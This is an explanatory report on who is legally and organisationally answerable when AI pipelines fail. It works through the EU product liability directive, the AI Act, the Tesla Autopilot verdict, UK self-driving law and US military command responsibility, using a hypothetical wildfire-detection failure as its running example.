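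Developers can also combine the designs by training the components together while keeping readable outputs between them, such as a list of nearby road users. This makes failures easier to investigate, but only if the planner uses those outputs. If it relies mainly on other signals inside the network, the list may correctly show a pedestrian while the car drives towards her. Engineers can check whether the planner uses the list by deleting the pedestrian from it and seeing whether the planned path changes.

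Crash records cannot yet show which of the two approaches is safer. Waymo's data compare its own cars with human drivers, and rival fleets differ in their sensors, maps and roads as well as in how their software is organised. A fair comparison would require both designs to use the same sensors and training data, and to drive on the same roads for long enough to compare their crash rates.

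## Who is answerable in law and within organisations?

Tests and safety cases can make failures less likely. When one still happens, the law has several ways of deciding who must explain it, pay for it or face punishment. These respond to an old worry that when a system has many makers, nobody will be held answerable, or the wrong person will.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied an idea from political theory, the problem of many hands, to software. When a product made by many people causes harm, perhaps none of them caused it alone, intended it or knew enough to prevent it, so none of them meets the usual conditions for blame. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, a missing hardware safeguard and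 the manufacturer's slow response to complaints all contributed.

The main reply is that blame does not shrink as the number of contributors grows. Two people who each neglect a duty can both be fully at fault. In the canyon fire, several companies built the system, but only the integrator had promised to test the selector on the detector's alarms. Nissenbaum recommended addressing the problem with clearer standards of care for programmers and strict liability for software, which makes the producer pay for harm from a defect even if no one was careless.

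*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the things a learning machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and experience, so even a careful maker or operator can't fully predict it.

Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that such a gap is not inevitable, because people still decide how to design these machines and whether to release them. An agency that installs a selector whose mistakes nobody can predict has chosen to take that risk and can answer for the choice. Her argument works well for most pipelines. The selector's failure at dusk, for example, was a surprise only because nobody had tested it at dusk. If a failure would have surprised even someone who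 had tested properly, there may be nobody to blame, though somebody still has to bear the loss.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls wrongly on the nearest human operator, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The paper's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

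The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, but prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The nearest human is sometimes at fault, though, and this operator was watching a show when her job was to watch the road. Being the last safeguard does not excuse her, but it seems unfair that she alone faced charges when the NTSB had also criticised Uber's supervision. The overloaded dispatcher in the canyon fire is much closer to Elish's description.

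Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023), in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, point out that the many people who contribute to a system now often work for separate companies. One company's product may call a second company's model, which runs on a third company's servers. Each can see its own suppliers and customers but little beyond them, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. A few large providers also have much more power than the companies that build on their services. A manager can order two teams in the same company to share their logs, but a small integrator needs a contract or a law to get logs from a large supplier.

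### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the kind of law Nissenbaum wanted. It lets a person harmed by a defective product, including software, claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive covers products that companies first supply or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

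| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who is liable? | The product's manufacturer, including for a defective component that it built in or allowed others to build in. The maker of that component is liable too, if the component made the product defective |
| What if several companies are liable? | The injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them. Whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law |
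| What if someone else also contributed? | A third party's act or omission does not reduce the company's liability, but the injured person's own fault can |
| Can a contract limit what the injured person receives? | No |
| How long does the injured person have? | Three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and normally no more than ten years after the product's release |

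A component's maker escapes liability if it proves that the product's defectiveness is due to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer.

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For a chain of neural networks, this could mean attributing the failure without access to the system, a task that engineers themselves find hard. The directive therefore shifts some of the work to the defendant. Once claimants have shown that their case is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for its trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

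A further presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, even after disclosure. The court must then presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. Complexity alone is not enough, so a claimant who knows only that a neural network was involved and that a house burned down would probably lose. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

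### The canyon fire in a European court

Suppose the canyon is in the EU, the integrator delivered the wildfire watch in 2027, and none of the three components was defective by itself. The villagers, who value their twelve houses at €6 million, would probably sue the integrator because it made the complete product.

Claimants first have to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect. This standard applies to the product as a whole, so it can be defective even if every component passed its test. The court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with a wildfire watch, the court must also consider any failure to do so.

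The integrator could reply that nobody can expect such a system to catch every fire, but that is a weak answer for a system that regularly mistakes smoke at dusk for dust. The reply would be good if the selector had dropped one alarm at random, within its permitted error rate.

The villagers must also show that the defect caused their loss, which is harder than in a car crash because the wildfire watch did not start the fire. The directive helps them again, because the court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. The integrator could still win by showing that a crew sent at the first alarm would have arrived too late to save the houses.

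If the integrator can't show this, it owes the full €6 million. The suppliers owe nothing under the directive, because a component's maker is liable only if the component was defective. But a court would have to decide whether the selector was defective. Its makers would point to their written limit to daytime alarms, since a product's instructions count in deciding whether it is defective. The villagers might answer that anyone selling software to fire agencies could foresee that it would have to handle smoke at night.

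| What the court finds about the selector | Whom the villagers can claim from | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not defective | Integrator | Integrator |
| Defective, but the supplier proves that the system's design was to blame | Integrator | Integrator |
| Defective, and the supplier's defence fails | Integrator or selector's supplier, up to €6 million in all | The two share it under national law, if both can pay |

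In the last case, the integrator might still bear the full cost of compensation. A company that builds software from a small or very small enterprise into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from that supplier, and the directive makes the agreement binding.

The dispatcher's failure to open the list of dropped alarms would not reduce what the integrator owes. The fire agency's liability is less clear. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "has a product designed", which might cover an agency that commissioned the system. But the directive also requires that the manufacturer supplied or used the product in the course of a commercial activity, and the agency could argue that it did neither. If it isn't a manufacturer, the villagers would have to sue it under national law on public authorities.

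Only individuals can claim under the directive, though an insurer that has paid a villager can take over that villager's claim. The directive excludes property used only for work, so the owner of a burned sawmill would need another legal basis for a claim.

This seems a sensible way to place the loss. The villagers don't have to find the faulty interface. The integrator pays first, and it could have prevented the failure by running the missing test. It then has to attribute the failure if it wants to recover anything from a supplier. But a large supplier can write narrow conditions of use that leave a small integrator with the risk. The villagers would also go uncompensated if no component was defective and the integrator didn't have enough money or insurance, because they would have no supplier to claim against.

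### What the AI Act requires of component suppliers

The EU's AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before any harm happens, and authorities enforce them. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the current text, amended in July 2026. The provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Act lists systems for dispatching firefighters or setting priorities among emergencies as high-risk, so the wildfire watch would probably count.

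This could have helped in the canyon fire, but it leaves the two companies to work out which information is necessary. They might sign an agreement that covers documentation and technical support but omits the fact that the selector had been tested only on daytime alarms. The amended article is more specific about cases where one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then share its technical documentation and the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. The same list would be just as useful for component suppliers. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms for these suppliers, but using the terms will be voluntary.

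The Act's categories may also fit real supply chains badly. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes the providers of foundation models from the companies that fine-tune, integrate and deploy them. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that actual chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act and change faster.

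Article 25 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

### How a Florida jury divided the fault

In the United States, a jury often decides how much each party contributed to the harm. Benavides v. Tesla arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV that two people were standing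 beside. Jenkins's *US judge upholds $243 million verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

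None of the formulas for dividing responsibility would produce 33%. If either an attentive driver or a safer design would have prevented the crash, the Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each. The formulas count the changes that could have prevented the crash, but the jurors were judging how badly each party had behaved.

The rule for dividing damages matters as much as the percentages of fault. Tesla's $42.6 million share is a third of the losses, which the jury put at about $129 million. Under the EU directive, McGee's carelessness would not have reduced Tesla's liability to the victims, so a European court that found the car defective could have ordered Tesla to pay for the whole loss. But the directive covers only compensation, so Tesla would not have owed the $200 million in punitive damages under it.

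The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Chamber and other business groups object to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, especially as the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

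Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to overturn the $243 million judgment against Tesla over an Autopilot crash. If the court doesn't, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cap would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation.

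The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company answerable for its design even when the driver was plainly careless, whereas no company was held answerable in the criminal case over the Tempe crash. Other juries don't have to follow this verdict, though.

### One answerable organisation, named in advance

More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to avoid some of this delay by settling who is answerable before a car goes on the road. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if one organisation, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives. The entity may be the carmaker or the software developer, and it must be of good repute, financially sound and able to meet its obligations.

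The person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person cannot be guilty of offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding. They remain responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and must take over if the car signals them to and allows enough time. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on duties such as responding to breakdowns.

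If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the authorised entity or suspend the authorisation without first working out whether perception or planning was at fault. Individuals as well as companies can commit the crime of withholding or falsifying safety information. Victims are compensated separately. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer pays them first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was liable.

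This scheme would make Elish's crumple zone much less of a problem, because the law protects the person in the seat and names a company that can change the software. The authorised entity still has to settle matters with its suppliers privately, and a bad contract could leave it paying for a fault it couldn't have found. The scheme also depends on a regulator that can refuse permission. No such regulator exists for wildfire watches, but an agency could get part of the benefit by refusing to switch on a watch until a single organisation accepts responsibility for the whole pipeline. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

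### What the US military requires

These laws offer little to victims of a mistaken military strike. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, for example. In the United States, the main policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its requirements include the following:

- Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
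- Testing must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions.
- The weapon must keep to the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.
- People who authorise or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, summarises.
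- Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

"Appropriate levels" of judgment do not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. The directive is also a policy that the Pentagon can change, and it gives victims no right to compensation.

The requirements above are those of the January 2023 text. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to that text within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year after that. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while preserving clear lines of accountability. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would guard against the risks if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment.

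The directive may not cover a system like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve and does not fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would make sense for a pipeline, because a harmful decision may in effect have been made by the time a target reaches the top of a list. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller revision that clarifies the existing terms.

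### Can a commander rely on a recommendation?

The law of war deals with a commander's own decisions separately from crimes by subordinates. A commander who orders a strike must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must not order it if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, so a commander can make a fatal mistake without committing a crime. Relying on software does not excuse a commander who skips a feasible check or ignores a known reason to doubt the software. The reported alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike could be such a reason.

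Command responsibility in the strict sense concerns crimes by people under the commander's authority. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions require commanders to prevent and suppress such crimes. Commanders can be guilty if they knew of a crime, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and did not take the feasible steps to stop it. Software can't commit a crime, so this doctrine covers a bad software recommendation only if a subordinate acted criminally in producing or using it.

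Those who think this is enough can point out that it always identifies a person with the authority to refuse. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising the June memorandum, notes that commanders at every level remain personally accountable. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example from a 2009 battle in Afghanistan, in which Ramos commanded a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, the snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his own commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

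Ramos concludes that software should point out contradictions in such reports, but that in close ground combat a person must decide whether to kill. The story is good evidence that a person can accept responsibility in a way no machine can, but weaker evidence that human judgment prevents errors, since a person was in charge and all the sources were wrong at once.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a harder situation, in which an officer receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI system with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer did not build the system and can't fully audit it. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. The article argues that the reasonable commander test still applies, but that Australia has published no standard for what a reasonable commander should do with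 such a recommendation.

Time pressure also weakens the view that command responsibility is enough. If further checks were not feasible and the system had a good record, the commander's reliance on it may have been reasonable, in which case the commander is not guilty. The people who left an error in a database or bought an untested model were probably careless at most, and carelessness is rarely a war crime. A pipeline can therefore make a commander's reliance more reasonable while leaving nobody criminally responsible for the result. A military that punished the commander anyway would be using that person as a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they could not reasonably have prevented.

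States can owe reparations for an unlawful strike even if no individual committed a crime, though victims seldom have a court where they can claim them. Command responsibility is a good rule for commanders who recklessly approve strikes, but it does little about upstream faults, which someone else has to find and fix.

Other countries use different words for what they expect of the people in charge. British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility, while 42 states argued in 2025 for "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, the American, British and NATO versions rest on the same law and differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply.

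### Contracts, logs and shared incidents

A court can order a company to explain a failure, but the company can do so only if someone inside it had the relevant information. A company may also have the information and not disclose it, as when Cruise failed to tell officials about the dragging. An organisation that runs a pipeline should therefore name one person who receives every incident report and can pay for tests or switch the system off. Without those powers, blame would only shift from the dispatcher to a manager who also had little control over the failure.

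The named person can't give suppliers orders, so contracts have to set out what suppliers must do. Each supplier should list the assumptions that a safety case needs, state how its component is known to fail, give notice before an update, and hand over its logs after an accident.

Customers may resist limits on use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Pentagon's coercive measures against Anthropic, which refused to remove some safeguards from its contract. A supplier that can't forbid a use can still state in writing that it never tested the model for that use.

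Logs need to show each component's inputs as well as outputs, the software version, what the dispatcher's screen showed and what the dispatcher did. The Cove proposes a similar procedure for strikes, in which the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before deciding. For strikes above a set level of risk, a second officer would also have to agree. A written record would then go to a later review.

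It also matters how long companies keep these records and who holds them. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the villagers have three years to sue under the product liability directive. If the integrator deleted its logs after seven months, it might have nothing to disclose, and a court might not treat this as a refusal. The contract should therefore require the integrator to keep its logs longer. In the Key Largo case, The Washington Post reported in 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have key data from the crash, and that an expert working for the victims' side then recovered it from the car's computer. Storing a copy with someone other than the likely defendant would reduce the risk of such a dispute.

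Sharing incident reports matters most when one supplier sells the same component to many customers. If the selector has dropped smoke at dusk in one canyon, every other agency that uses it needs to know before its next fire. Companies may hesitate to report failures frankly because the reports could become evidence in court. Aviation and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act address this by having investigators look for causes without assigning blame, while the courts decide liability separately.

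The EU directive gives companies a reason to act on such reports. A company that still controls its software can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale, if the defect came from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. Once the selector's supplier has heard about the first canyon, it could owe large damages if it leaves the other agencies with the old version.
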